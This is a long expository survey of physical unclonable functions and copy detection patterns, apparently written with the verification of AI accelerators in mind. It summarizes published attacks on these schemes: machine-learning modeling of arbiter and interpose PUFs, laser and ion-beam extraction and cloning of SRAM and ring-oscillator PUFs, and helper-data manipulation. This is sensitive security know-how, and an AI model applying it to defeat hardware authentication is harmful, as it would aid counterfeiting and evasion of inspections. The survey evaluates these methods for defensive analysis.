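Fifteen years later there was still little direct evidence. In *SoK*, a survey of 31 anti-counterfeiting methods, Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024) report that researchers often assume paper is unclonable. They say they know of no earlier study that explains why. Their explanation is that most of the randomness arises when wet pulp settles on a wire mesh and the fibers tangle, a process that nobody can control or describe with a compact formula. This is a good reason to think a paper mill could not produce two identical sheets, but it does not settle whether a forger could alter a finished sheet enough to fool a scanner.

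### Printed patterns that are hard to copy

Copy detection patterns spare a company that sells millions of boxes from having to scan each one before it leaves the factory. The company generates a random grid of black and white cells on a computer, keeps the file as a template, and prints the grid at the finest resolution its press can manage. Ink spreads on the paper and blurs some of the detail. A counterfeiter who scans and reprints the grid loses more detail, and software can look for the difference by comparing a photograph of the box with the template.

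Such a pattern is at best partly a PUF, because its design is deliberate and anyone with the file and the press can print as many as they like. Only the way the ink spreads is beyond anyone's control. Sellers nevertheless often called the patterns virtually impossible to copy. Picard (2008), in *On the Security of Copy Detectable Images*, tried to quantify that claim and found that under certain conditions a verifier would be extremely unlikely to mistake a copy for an original.

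Machine learning changed those conditions, because a neural network trained on enough pairs of templates and prints can undo much of the damage from printing. The counterfeiter then prints from a reconstructed template, so the copy loses much less detail than one printed directly from a scan. Taran, Bonev and Voloshynovskiy (2019) studied an early version of this attack in *Clonability of anti-counterfeiting printable graphical codes*.

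In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network attack on patterns printed by two industrial presses, the HP Indigo 5500 and 7600. They assumed that the counterfeiter had the same kind of press as the manufacturer and their own training examples. On the hardest patterns, which had equal numbers of black and white cells, the network got about 6% to 8% of the cells wrong, compared with 18% to 20% for calling every dark spot black and every light spot white.

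The team then printed the reconstructions and tested detectors on them. A detector trained only on genuine prints accepted 26% of the fakes of patterns from the 5500 and rejected 11% of the originals. For the 7600, it accepted none of the fakes but still rejected 10% of the originals. A detector trained on fakes as well did much better, with both error rates at about 0.2% in the best case. But a manufacturer may not have examples of the next counterfeiter's fakes to train on.

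Defenders first replied that the detectors were too simple. Khermaza, Tkachenko and Picard (2021), in *Can Copy Detection Patterns be copied?*, argued that researchers had been judging copies by the share of wrong cells, and that careful image processing can expose copies that score well on this measure. *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021) found that checks by phone were feasible even when the detector had never seen a fake, at least for the four types of copy tested. Tkachenko later conceded part of the point in *Can printable unclonable codes be copied?* (2023), which concluded that detectors that only measure how well a print correlates with its template are no longer adequate. One such detector accepted 12% to 17% of the fakes of patterns from the 5500 and rejected 18% of the originals.

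A newer approach is to identify the press that made a print, since every printer leaves small, repeatable marks on its output. Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, trained an image model to identify the press and detect reprints. The model wrongly rejected 4.2% of the originals and accepted 0.5% of the fakes, an average error of 2.3%. Simply comparing prints with the template gave an average error of 27% to 29%. The model also rejected every fake of two kinds it had not been trained on. But the test included only 288 originals and 576 fakes, from two presses and one scanner, and the method assumes the verifier knows all the candidate presses in advance.

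The most effective response so far is to record every print, which the original method avoided. In *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing*, Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy (2026) photograph each pattern after printing to capture how the ink spread on that particular box. Because the factory's camera differs from a customer's phone, a neural network combines the photograph with the template to predict how the pattern should look in an image taken by the phone.

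They measured how often a randomly chosen original matches its reference better than a randomly chosen copy does, so guessing would score 50%. With the template alone as the reference, the score was 50% to 69%, depending on the phone and the method of comparison. Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024), in *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, had tested an earlier fix on several phones. It predicts the photograph from the template, without recording each print. References of that kind scored 63% to 83%. Recording each print raised the score to about 99%, even on an old iPhone and for a small piece of the pattern.

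If the scores for originals and copies follow bell curves of equal width, a figure of 99% here means that a threshold that accepts 5% of copies also rejects about 5% of originals. The error rate is therefore not 1%. The figure rises with larger pieces of the pattern, reaching about 99.9% with 9% of its area, which on the same assumption means errors of about 1.4%.

Recording each print makes the pattern much more like a PUF, because the check now depends on ink spread that nobody controlled. Oleksiyuk and colleagues say that counterfeiters cannot reproduce this variation. However, the copies they tested came from an attack on the template, which did not try to imitate the ink on a particular box. The result shows that the old attack fails against the new check. Nobody has yet reported an attack designed to defeat the new check.

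### Who holds the reader, and who holds the list

All these methods compare a reading with a record, so the verifier depends on whoever takes the reading and whoever keeps the record. Both are easy to overlook when a product's main selling point is that nobody can copy it.

If the inspector brings a trustworthy camera and points it at the object, the record can be public, as with Fetter and Garwin's weapon tags.

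If the record of enrolled responses is public, a holder who operates the reader can cheat by sending back the enrolled response without measuring the object. Pappu's team designed a protocol for this situation, which Rührmair and Holcomb describe with the example of a bank card. Before issuing the card, the bank tests its PUF with many random challenges and stores the responses in a secret list. Each time the customer uses a terminal, the bank sends a few of those challenges, compares the responses with its list, and deletes those entries. Someone who controls a dishonest terminal cannot prepare the responses in advance, because they do not know which of billions of possible challenges the bank will send next.

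The protocol needs a strong PUF and a list that stays secret. If the list leaks, the terminal can answer from it. The inspector can also run out of entries, since each one works only once and only someone with access to the token can add more. The protocol also does not prevent relay attacks.

Secret challenges help less for paper. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that a server could choose new patches at every check, so that a forger cannot know which part of the surface will be checked. This works against a forged sheet if the scanner can be trusted, but someone who controls the scanner and has once scanned the real sheet can calculate the right answer for any choice of patches. Nakra and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which someone feeds stored images into the system instead of a fresh scan. Face recognition systems defend against it by looking for signs of life, which paper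 lacks. Nakra and colleagues suggest asking for several images and examining them for signs of manipulation.

Clarkson and colleagues make the record less useful to a thief by storing a hash of the 3,200 bits instead of the bits themselves. A hash is a short number calculated from the bits that cannot feasibly be turned back into them. They also store enough error-correcting information to allow for a noisy scan. An issuer can even sign this record and print it on the document. If a database holds the full surface measurements instead, Nakra and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to work backwards from them to images that would pass.

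Keeping the record secret doesn't help if a cheat can change it. Nakra and colleagues point out that someone with access to the database could enroll a counterfeit under the genuine product's number, either during the original registration or later. Every honest reader would then accept the counterfeit as genuine. An inspector who enrolled eight accelerators last year has to be sure that nobody has altered their entries since, even if the contents were never secret.

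## Chips that regenerate a secret key from their own variation

A chip can measure its own physical variation and regenerate the same secret key from it each time it powers on. The verifier then needs only the matching public key, as with any digital signature, instead of a list of measurements.

Regenerating a key is difficult because every bit must be correct. A verifier can accept one of Pappu's tokens even when a quarter of its bits have changed, but a signing key with one wrong bit produces signatures that fail verification.

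### Why a memory cell prefers 0 or 1

The key usually comes from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory inside nearly every digital chip. According to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025), SRAM PUFs are the kind most commonly available to the public. They are weak PUFs, because a chip's entire set of responses fits in its own memory.

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, circuits that output 0 when their input is 1, and 1 when their input is 0. Each inverter feeds the other, so the cell can settle in only two states, which stand for 0 and 1. When the power comes on, the cell is in neither state and both inverters start to act at once. Their transistors should be identical, but each one switches on at a slightly different voltage. This mismatch usually determines the outcome, so most cells settle the same way every time. If the transistors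 match closely, electrical noise determines the outcome instead, and the cell may start as 0 one day and 1 the next.

For *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 small computer boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years. The team works for Intrinsic ID, which supplies SRAM PUFs to chip makers. At the start of the test, about 86% of the cells gave the same value in all of 1,000 consecutive readings. On average, a reading differed from the same chip's first reading in 2.49% of its bits.

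Readings from two different chips differed in 46.8% of their bits. Fair coin tosses would give 50%, but 62.7% of the bits in these readings were 1s. Two unrelated patterns with that bias should differ in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 ≈ 46.8% of their bits, so the bias alone explains the shortfall.

The pattern also changes with age. A transistor that stays switched on gradually needs a higher voltage to switch on. In a cell that keeps its starting value, this weakens the transistor that produced that value, so the cell's two sides become more evenly matched. After two years, readings differed from the first one in 2.97% of their bits. Earlier tests, which used heat and high voltage to speed up aging, had suggested a larger change, with a rise from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years.

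Temperature has a larger effect. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 boards with each of two closely related microcontrollers, which are small processors with built-in memory. They recorded a reference pattern for each board at 25 °C and compared later readings with it:

| Microcontroller | Bits changed at 10 °C | At 25 °C | At 50 °C |
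|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.3% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |

These are averages, but the worst reading had 11.4% of its bits wrong. Noise grows with the difference from the temperature at enrollment, so a chip needs more error correction if its maker enrolls it in a cool factory and a customer runs it hot. The test covered only 40 degrees of the 145-degree range in which both microcontrollers are supposed to work.

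Another common source is the ring oscillator. Designers often use it in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure, because most FPGAs set their SRAM to fixed values at startup, which wipes out the natural pattern. As Cook, Thompson and colleagues explain in *Cloning the Unclonable*, a ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so it never settles, and its output flips between 0 and 1 at a speed that depends on the transistors. The chip counts the flips in two such loops and records which is faster, which gives one bit. To make the bit more stable, the designer can build eight loops and compare only the fastest with the slowest.

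### Turning a noisy pattern into an exact key

In *Fuzzy Extractors*, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) defined what a method for correcting the noise must achieve. A fuzzy extractor takes a noisy measurement and produces a key and a second string that can be public. It reproduces exactly the same key from the public string and any later measurement close enough to the first. Someone who sees only the public string should find the key almost impossible to distinguish from random bits.

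PUF designers call the public string helper data. The chip can keep it in unprotected memory, and the key need not be stored anywhere.

For example, suppose five cells start as 1 0 1 1 0 at enrollment, and the chip picks a random secret bit, 1. The chip repeats the secret bit five times to get 1 1 1 1 1, then compares this string with the cells' values position by position, recording 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 0 1 0 0 1, is the helper data, which the chip saves while erasing everything else.

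On a later startup, noise flips the third cell, so the chip reads 1 0 0 1 0. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 1 1 0 1 1. Most of these bits are 1, so the secret bit was 1. The chip does the same for its other groups of cells and hashes the recovered bits to produce the key.

Anyone who reads the helper data 0 1 0 0 1 can work out that the cells started either as 1 0 1 1 0 or as the exact opposite. That leaves only two of the 32 possible starting patterns for five cells, so the group provides at most one secret bit.

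### The cost of a 128-bit key

Suppose that a chip needs a 128-bit key and uses 15 cells for each bit. Each cell has a 10% chance of differing from its enrolled value, which is a little better than the worst reading in the temperature test. A key bit comes out wrong if at least 8 of its 15 cells have flipped:

one key bit wrong = Σ (k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁵

whole key wrong = 1 − (1 − 3.4 × 10⁻⁵)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0043

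Each key bit fails about 3 times in 100,000, so a chip with a 128-bit key gets the key wrong about once in 230 starts. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) reports that designers commonly aim for at most one failure in a million. Reaching that target by repetition alone would take 31 cells per bit. If the cells flipped only 3% of the time, as on the two-year-old boards at room temperature, 15 would be enough.

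The calculation treats all cells as equally noisy, but most hardly ever flip and a few flip constantly. Delvaux and colleagues warn that failure rates therefore vary from chip to chip. A chip with several unstable cells in the same group will fail much more often than average.

The key uses 1,920 cells, and the helper data reveals all but 128 bits of their pattern. Those 128 bits are secret only if the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The helper data splits each group of cells into two sets that started with opposite values. If 62.7% of the cells start as 1, as on Wang and colleagues' boards, an attacker who guesses that the larger set started as 1 will be right about 85% of the time.

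Each group then contributes only about 0.24 bits of secrecy, and the whole key about 31 bits, according to a formula that Delvaux and colleagues derived. The attacker's best single guess at the key therefore has about one chance in 2 billion of being right, compared with one in 2¹²⁸ for a truly random key. The designer could make up the loss by hashing more groups together, but would need about 530 of them, or nearly 8,000 cells. The chip would then also fail more often, at about 1.8% of starts, because it would have to get more groups right.

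Many real designs save cells by using short repetition to remove most of the errors and a stronger code to correct the rest. For unbiased cells with a 10% error rate, a designer could use groups of five cells followed by two 127-bit blocks of a standard BCH code, each carrying 64 secret bits and correcting up to 10 errors. This takes 1,270 cells and fails about once in 30 million starts. Wang and colleagues say that existing codes can handle error rates of up to 25%, and that other methods can remove a bias as strong as 75% to 25%.

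The designer can also leave out unstable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) does this for small battery-free sensors. The error rate was 1% at room temperature and 1.3% to 1.7% after heating or five hours of continuous use, low enough for a simple code that corrects one error per block. But this selection can weaken the key. Delvaux and colleagues showed that if the cells are biased toward 1, the most stable ones are even more biased toward it.

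### Nothing to read while the chip is off

An alternative is to burn a key into fuses, as NVIDIA does with its Blackwell GPUs. Fuses keep their state without power, so the key is always physically present on the chip. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues note in *No Place to Hide* that attackers can read such fuses with a scanning electron microscope.

An SRAM PUF holds no key while the chip is off. Only the helper data and the slight mismatches between transistors remain, and the mismatches are much harder to read than a blown fuse. An SRAM PUF is also cheap, because the chip already has the memory.

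A thief who switches the chip on has to attack it while it is running, when its sensors may detect the attack and erase the key. This is the main security benefit of a PUF over fuses, and it matters most for chips in a warehouse or in transit.

### Copying the chip

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin read and copied the startup patterns of SRAM PUFs they had set up on ordinary microcontrollers. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, scanned a laser across the back of a chip and recovered the pattern from tiny changes in the current the chip drew. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) then made a physical clone. They used a focused ion beam, an instrument for modifying individual circuits, to alter transistors in another chip until it started up with the same pattern as the original. The altered memory still worked normally.

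The clone shows that at least this design is not strictly unclonable. Cook and colleagues point out that making it took expensive equipment and detailed knowledge of the chip's layout. A cheating holder would rarely need a physical clone, because anyone who has read the pattern can combine it with the public helper data to calculate the key, then put the key on a laptop. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs are only marginally more secure than conventional key storage, because standard equipment for diagnosing faulty chips can recover the full pattern.

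Some attacks do not require opening the chip. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs by exploiting the short time that memory takes to lose its contents after the power goes off. They tested the attack on two 65-nanometer designs. The attack works against PUFs that share the device's ordinary memory, and they suggested using the same effect as a defense.

Cloning a ring-oscillator PUF was cheaper. Cook and colleagues started with two FPGAs whose 128-bit responses differed in 55 places. They deliberately wore out selected parts of one chip until its response matched the other's, which took two days, a standard power supply and the manufacturer's own design tools. In another two-day experiment, they reversed all 128 bits of a chip's response. They used the more stable design, with eight loops per bit, so simpler versions would probably be easier to clone.

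The attacker has to know exactly where each oscillator is on the chip, and the wear leaves traces. The oscillators that the team slowed down were on average 0.2 MHz slower than their neighbors before the cloning and 2.7 MHz slower afterwards. A verifier who can measure individual oscillators could look for such outliers, but one who only sees the key or a signature made with it could not. *Non-Invasive Attack on Ring Oscillator-based PUFs through Localized X-Ray Irradiation* reports that X-rays can also significantly change a single chosen oscillator.

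### Changing the helper data

An attacker may be able to recover the key by altering the helper data, without measuring the PUF. The helper data is public and often stored in unprotected memory, so an attacker who has the chip can change the data and see whether the chip still works. If a change makes the chip fail more often, the attacker learns something about the cells involved, and repeating this many times can reveal the key. Dodis and colleagues did not consider such active attacks in their original definition, and referred readers to later work on them.

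In *Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (2013), Delvaux and Verbauwhede found that attackers could recover part or all of the key from several published ring-oscillator designs. In *Attacking PUF-Based Pattern Matching Key Generators via Helper Data Manipulation* (2013), they also attacked a type of key generator that matches patterns instead of using an error-correcting code.

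The danger depends on the design. Delvaux and colleagues later found that the kind of code used in nearly all published designs resists an attack that recovers a long key one section at a time. Schemes that keep only the most stable cells were much more vulnerable, because their helper data lists the chosen cells, and an attacker who changes the list can learn which cells have the same value.

### A regenerated key is still a key

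A year after the clone, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues raised a more general objection in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*. To use the key, the chip has to regenerate it, hold it in registers and pass it to the circuits that encrypt or sign. An attacker can read the key there, or read the data after the chip has decrypted it, without attacking the PUF. They concluded that against someone able to open the chip, a PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation".

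In 2016, Lohrke and colleagues built a key generator that used a PUF to decrypt a stored key on a 60-nanometer FPGA. They then aimed an infrared laser through the back of the chip and read both the PUF's output and the decrypted key from the registers. They estimated that probing several points this way takes minutes, compared with days for an older method that makes physical contact with the wires. But the keys in the demonstration were only 8 bits long, and the team knew where on the chip to look.

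Opening a chip doesn't disturb its SRAM pattern enough to destroy the key, although people had hoped it would. Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response. Manufacturers want the pattern to survive heat, cold and years of use, and a pattern that does will probably survive careful tampering too. If the attack flips a few cells, the error correction repairs them.

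According to Lohrke and colleagues, FPGA makers argued that a PUF makes key storage safer because the chip contains no permanent key for an attacker to read. The chips also restrict electrical access to the PUF's challenges and responses, which blocks most of the earlier attacks. The makers had some reason to worry less about attacks through the back of the chip, since older optical methods worked poorly on small transistors.

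The first two points are sound, but they concern attackers who have a switched-off chip or are limited to its electrical connections, not attackers who use a laser to read a register while the key is in it. Small transistors do make the laser attack harder, but Lohrke and colleagues replied that the blocks of logic in their FPGA were about 6 micrometers tall, several times the size of the laser spot, and that special lenses could already pick out single transistors in 14-nanometer chips. In *Chypnosis* (2025), Mitard, Monfared and colleagues read secrets from the registers of 28-nanometer FPGAs despite sensors that should have triggered the secrets' erasure.

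A designer can also have the chip erase the key immediately after use. This gives an attacker less time, but one who owns the chip can restart it as often as necessary.

None of these experiments recovered a full-length key from a commercial SRAM PUF in a chip as advanced as a current AI accelerator. Doing so would take a well-equipped laboratory and probably months of preparation. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* puts the price of its laser setup at about $250,000, though this is only a rough guide because the target was a payment-style card with no PUF. That price would deter most thieves but not a government that wanted to hide thousands of accelerators. The government would, however, have to repeat the extraction for each chip.

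As a remedy, Helfmeier and colleagues propose making the key depend on the physical condition of the whole chip, for example by measuring a protective coating that nobody can cut through without changing the measurement. Such a PUF can also be part of a casing, though *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) identifies the connection between the measuring circuit and the key generator as a weak point in that design.

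If the inspector's eight accelerators derived their signing keys from SRAM PUFs, the holder would find the keys harder to extract than if they were stored in fuses. But an extracted key would be as easy to copy as any other, and a PUF doesn't prevent a relay, because the chips would regenerate their keys wherever the holder moved them.

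## Chips that answer many challenges, and the software models that imitate them

In *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues proposed a strong PUF made from ordinary digital circuits. The chip never computes a key, so there is no key to extract. It works like Pappu's token, but with electrical signals in place of laser light. As with the token, the verifier keeps a secret list of challenges and uses each one only once.

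Someone who overhears a check learns only the answers to questions that will not be asked again. The answers come from tiny differences in the speed of the chip's wires and transistors, not from a stored number, and Gassend and colleagues expected that opening the chip would disturb those differences. In their example, the owner of a smart card can lend it to a friend and, once it is returned, keep using it without worrying that the friend made a copy.

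All of this works only if old responses don't help predict new ones. In the best-known design, however, a few thousand responses are enough to predict nearly all the others.

### A race between two signals

That design, the arbiter PUF, sends two copies of an electrical signal through a chain of stages at the same time, one on an upper path and one on a lower path. Each stage takes one bit of the challenge. If the bit is 0, the signals stay on their paths, and if it is 1, they swap. At the end of the chain, a small circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. The two paths have identical layouts, so the signals should arrive together, but small differences between transistors make one slightly faster.

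A chain of 64 stages accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Recording every response at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

The 2002 circuit had the same switched paths but no arbiter. It fed the signal back to the start of the chain and counted how often the signal went around. Gassend and colleagues found that delays on identically programmed chips differed by about 1%, while noise changed a chip's readings by about 0.01%. The arbiter, which appeared in papers from 2004, replaced the counting with a single comparison.

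### Why 65 numbers describe the whole chip

Let Δᵢ be the delay of the signal on the upper path after stage i, minus that of the signal on the lower path. Let sᵢ be +1 if the challenge bit for stage i is 0, and −1 if it is 1. Swapping the signals reverses the sign of the difference so far. The stage then adds its own small difference, aᵢ if the signals went straight and bᵢ if they crossed.

It helps to split this addition into an average, mᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, and half the gap, dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ)/2. The stage then adds mᵢ + sᵢdᵢ, so:

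Δᵢ = sᵢ(Δᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ) + mᵢ

Every later swap reverses the sign of what a stage contributed. Working through all n stages and collecting the terms gives:

Δₙ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ + wₙ₊₁

φᵢ = sᵢ × sᵢ₊₁ × … × sₙ

Here w₁ = d₁, the last weight is wₙ₊₁ = mₙ, and each weight in between is wᵢ = dᵢ + mᵢ₋₁. If φ also gets a final entry that is always 1, the whole chip reduces to one line:

response = sign(w · φ(c))

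The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Anyone can calculate φ from the challenge c, so the weights w are the only secret. A chain with 64 stages has 128 physical differences, two per stage, but they affect the response only through 65 weights.

In a chain of three stages with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 picoseconds, the challenge 0 1 0 gives φ values of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The weighted sum is −3 − 2 + 1 + 1 = −3, so the upper signal arrives first. Changing the first bit to 1 changes only φ₁, and the sum becomes 3 − 2 + 1 + 1 = +3, so the lower signal arrives first.

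Gassend and colleagues saw this weakness. They wrote that if delays simply add up, an attacker could work out the plain two-path circuit from a number of measurements proportional to its length. They tested the assumption on a simpler 12-stage circuit by measuring its delay for all 4,096 challenges. Adding up delays gave errors of 5 to 30 parts per million, about the same size as the changes caused by the environment. As a remedy, they proposed adding components that make the delay on one path depend on the signal in the other. They argued that an accurate model would still be hard to build, but called for more analysis.

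### Learning the weights from the responses

A response from an arbiter PUF reveals only the sign of Δ, but this is enough for an attacker to estimate the weights. The attacker starts with random weights, predicts the known responses, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, tested software models on simulated PUFs, using one core of a consumer computer that cost less than 1,000 euros. The table includes some results for the XOR arbiter PUF, a stronger design that combines several chains.

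| PUF | Known responses | Accuracy on new challenges | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, 64 stages | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| One chain, 64 stages | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| One chain, 128 stages | 39,200 | 99.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| Four chains, 64 stages | 12,000 | 99% | 3.7 minutes |
| Five chains, 64 stages | 80,000 | 99% | 2.1 hours |
| Six chains, 64 stages | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |

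A model with 95% accuracy is as reliable as a real arbiter PUF, since about 5% of the chip's own responses change when the temperature shifts by 45 °C. A verifier who wants to accept the genuine chip on a hot day therefore has to accept the model too. If the verifier sends 128 challenges and allows 32 wrong answers, as in the earlier example of a 128-bit reading, the model would pass with about six wrong.

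For a single chain, the number of responses an attacker needs is roughly:

responses ≈ 0.5 × (stages + 1) / error rate

Doubling the number of stages therefore squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the attacker's work in collecting responses. At a million responses per second, collecting 2,555 takes less than three milliseconds. An attacker without access to the chip can record the challenges and responses that many protocols send unencrypted during ordinary checks. Using each challenge only once stops the attacker from replaying old responses, but not from using them to learn the weights.

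Simulated chips follow the linear model exactly, but real chips might not. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues tested the attacks using more than four million responses from real chips. The attacks on arbiter and XOR arbiter PUFs worked almost as well as in simulation.

These attacks don't affect an SRAM PUF that has a single response and keeps it inside the chip, because there are no further responses to predict.

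### Combining several chains

The XOR arbiter PUF, introduced in 2007, runs several chains on the same challenge and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The attacker sees only this combined result. Four chains of 64 stages still have only 260 weights, but finding them is much harder because training often gets stuck on a bad solution and has to start again. With l chains of n stages and N known responses, Rührmair and colleagues expected the number of restarts to grow roughly in proportion to:

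(n + 1)ˡ / (l! × N)

For 64 stages, going from five chains to six multiplies this by about 11 if the attacker has the same number of responses.

But every added chain also makes the PUF noisier, because an error in any one chain flips the output. If each chain gives its normal response 98% of the time and errors are independent, then l chains together do so with probability:

(1 + 0.96ˡ) / 2

This is about 92% for four chains, 86% for eight and 64% for 32, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Rührmair and colleagues found no way to make the attacker's work grow exponentially without making the noise grow exponentially too. They suggested longer chains as a practical answer, since extra stages did not make the responses less stable. Eight chains of 512 stages could be manufactured and were beyond the reach of their attack.

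### Learning from the noise

In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker showed that an attacker can infer the weights from the noise. A chain's response is unstable when the race is nearly a tie, so an unstable response means that Δ is close to zero. In an XOR arbiter PUF, a near-tie in any chain can make the combined output unstable.

The attacker sends the same challenges several times and records which responses vary. The attacker then guesses at the weights of one chain and calculates from each guess which challenges should produce near-ties in that chain. The guesses that best match the recorded instability are kept, varied slightly and tested again. Near-ties in the other chains add noise to the comparison but do not prevent it from working. The attacker can therefore find the chains one at a time instead of all at once, which removes the exponential growth that was supposed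 to protect the design.

Becker simulated PUFs with 128 stages per chain, each chain giving its normal response 98% of the time:

| Chains | PUF gives its normal response | Challenge-response pairs used | Attack time on 16 processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 1.8 hours |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 3.3 hours |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 30.5 hours |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2 million | 60 hours |

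In these tests each chain received its own challenges. When all chains received the same challenges, as in the classic design, the attack on up to 16 chains needed the same number of pairs. Making the chains less noisy protects them only a little. With eight chains that were each 99.8% reliable, the attack needed 2.5 million pairs and about 17 hours.

Becker also attacked a commercial radio tag that its sellers promoted for medicines, luxury goods, access control and payments. The tag's 64-stage PUF combined four responses from a single chain, so the older kind of attack was enough. Becker needed data from four runs of the tag's protocol, which took less than 200 milliseconds to collect, and about 40 seconds of computing on a laptop. The resulting model was right 85.8% of the time, while the genuine tags gave consistent responses 87.5% of the time. The attack worked on all ten tags Becker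 tested. A programmable card that cost less than $25 then ran the model, and the supplier's software accepted it as a genuine tag.

To test the noise-based attack on real chips, Becker combined the outputs of eight tags, which made each response depend on 32 races. The attack succeeded with 400,000 challenge-response pairs. With that many races combined, the output was only 56% reliable, too noisy for any practical use.

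### The interpose PUF

In *The Interpose PUF* (2019), Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues proposed a design meant to resist both kinds of attack. It uses two XOR arbiter PUFs. The first takes the challenge and produces one bit, which the circuit inserts into the middle of the same challenge. The second PUF then responds to the longer challenge. The attacker sees only this response, not the inserted bit.

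The hidden bit affects the final response for only about half of all challenges, so the chains in the first PUF influence the output less than those in the second. This defeated Becker's attack, which works best when all chains contribute equally to the noise. Nguyen and colleagues argued that against other attacks, each chain in the first PUF counted as half a chain in the second. They recommended one chain in the first PUF and ten in the second, each with a 64-bit challenge. They described the design as rigorously proved secure against all known machine learning attacks.

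A year later, Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020) described an attack outside that list in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*. Three of the interpose PUF's six designers co-wrote the paper. The attack first fills in the hidden bit at random. For about half the challenges the bit makes no difference, and for half of the rest the guess is right, so about 75% of the training examples are correct. The wrong examples do not point consistently to any other set of weights, so logistic regression can still find an accurate model of the second PUF.

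The attacker can use that model to work backwards to the hidden bit. When the bit affects the response, only one value produces the response the attacker observed. These values are the first PUF's responses, so the attacker trains a model of the first PUF on them. The attacker then uses each model to improve the other over a few rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues' rule implied that an interpose PUF with eight chains in each part would be as strong as an XOR arbiter PUF with 12 chains. The new attack took about as much computing as attacking an XOR arbiter PUF with eight chains. The hardest cases required up to 750 million responses and between one and eight weeks on an eight-core machine. All the data were simulated. At a million responses per second, collecting 750 million would take about 12.5 minutes.

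The largest version they broke had one chain in the first part and nine in the second, just short of the recommended size. By their comparison, the recommended version was still about as hard to model as an XOR arbiter PUF with ten chains, compared with the ten and a half its designers had claimed.

That margin has since shrunk. Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Neural-Network-Based Modeling Attacks on XOR Arbiter PUFs Revisited* that neural networks can attack larger XOR arbiter and interpose PUFs than before, faster and with orders of magnitude fewer responses. Researchers also adapted the noise-based attack to the interpose PUF and recovered all of its individual chains. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes a method that recovers single chains by choosing which challenges to send, even where earlier noise-based attacks fail. Its tests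 included PUFs on an FPGA.

More recent work concentrates on how to test designs. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns designers not to infer security from the number of possible challenges, and recommends measuring resistance to modeling as a main criterion. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) focuses on determining where that resistance ends.

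### What the defenses cost

Designers have tried to make the responses harder to model, harder to collect or harder to see.

Designers usually make these PUFs harder to model by adding circuits whose delays don't simply add up. In a feed-forward arbiter PUF, an extra arbiter partway along the chain sets one of the later switches. Rührmair and colleagues modeled such a PUF, with 64 stages and seven of these loops, at 99.4% accuracy in their best run. In a real one, only about 90% of the responses stay stable when conditions change, and according to Nguyen and colleagues, adding more loops makes the PUF too unreliable to use. Other designers have run transistors at unusually low voltages or used chains of amplifiers. *Design Exploration and Security Assessment of PUF-on-PUF Implementations* (2022) reports that these circuits resisted older learning methods better, but that nobody had shown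 any of them to resist deep neural networks.

Noise limits how many chains a designer can combine, so another approach is to remove the noise first. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that an XOR arbiter PUF can be stable with any number of chains if each chain runs its race several times and outputs the majority result. Nguyen and colleagues object that the repeated races slow the PUF down and require extra memory. An attacker can also bring the noise back with extreme temperatures or voltages.

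A PUF is harder to model when strangers can get fewer responses from it. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) studies a design that gives each chain a different challenge. This makes modeling from ordinary responses harder but noise-based attacks easier. To block the noise-based attacks, the design relies on a "lockdown" protocol that closes the PUF's open interface. Nguyen and colleagues point out that lockdown needs a random number generator, counters and other parts, which is a lot of hardware for a tag that costs a few cents.

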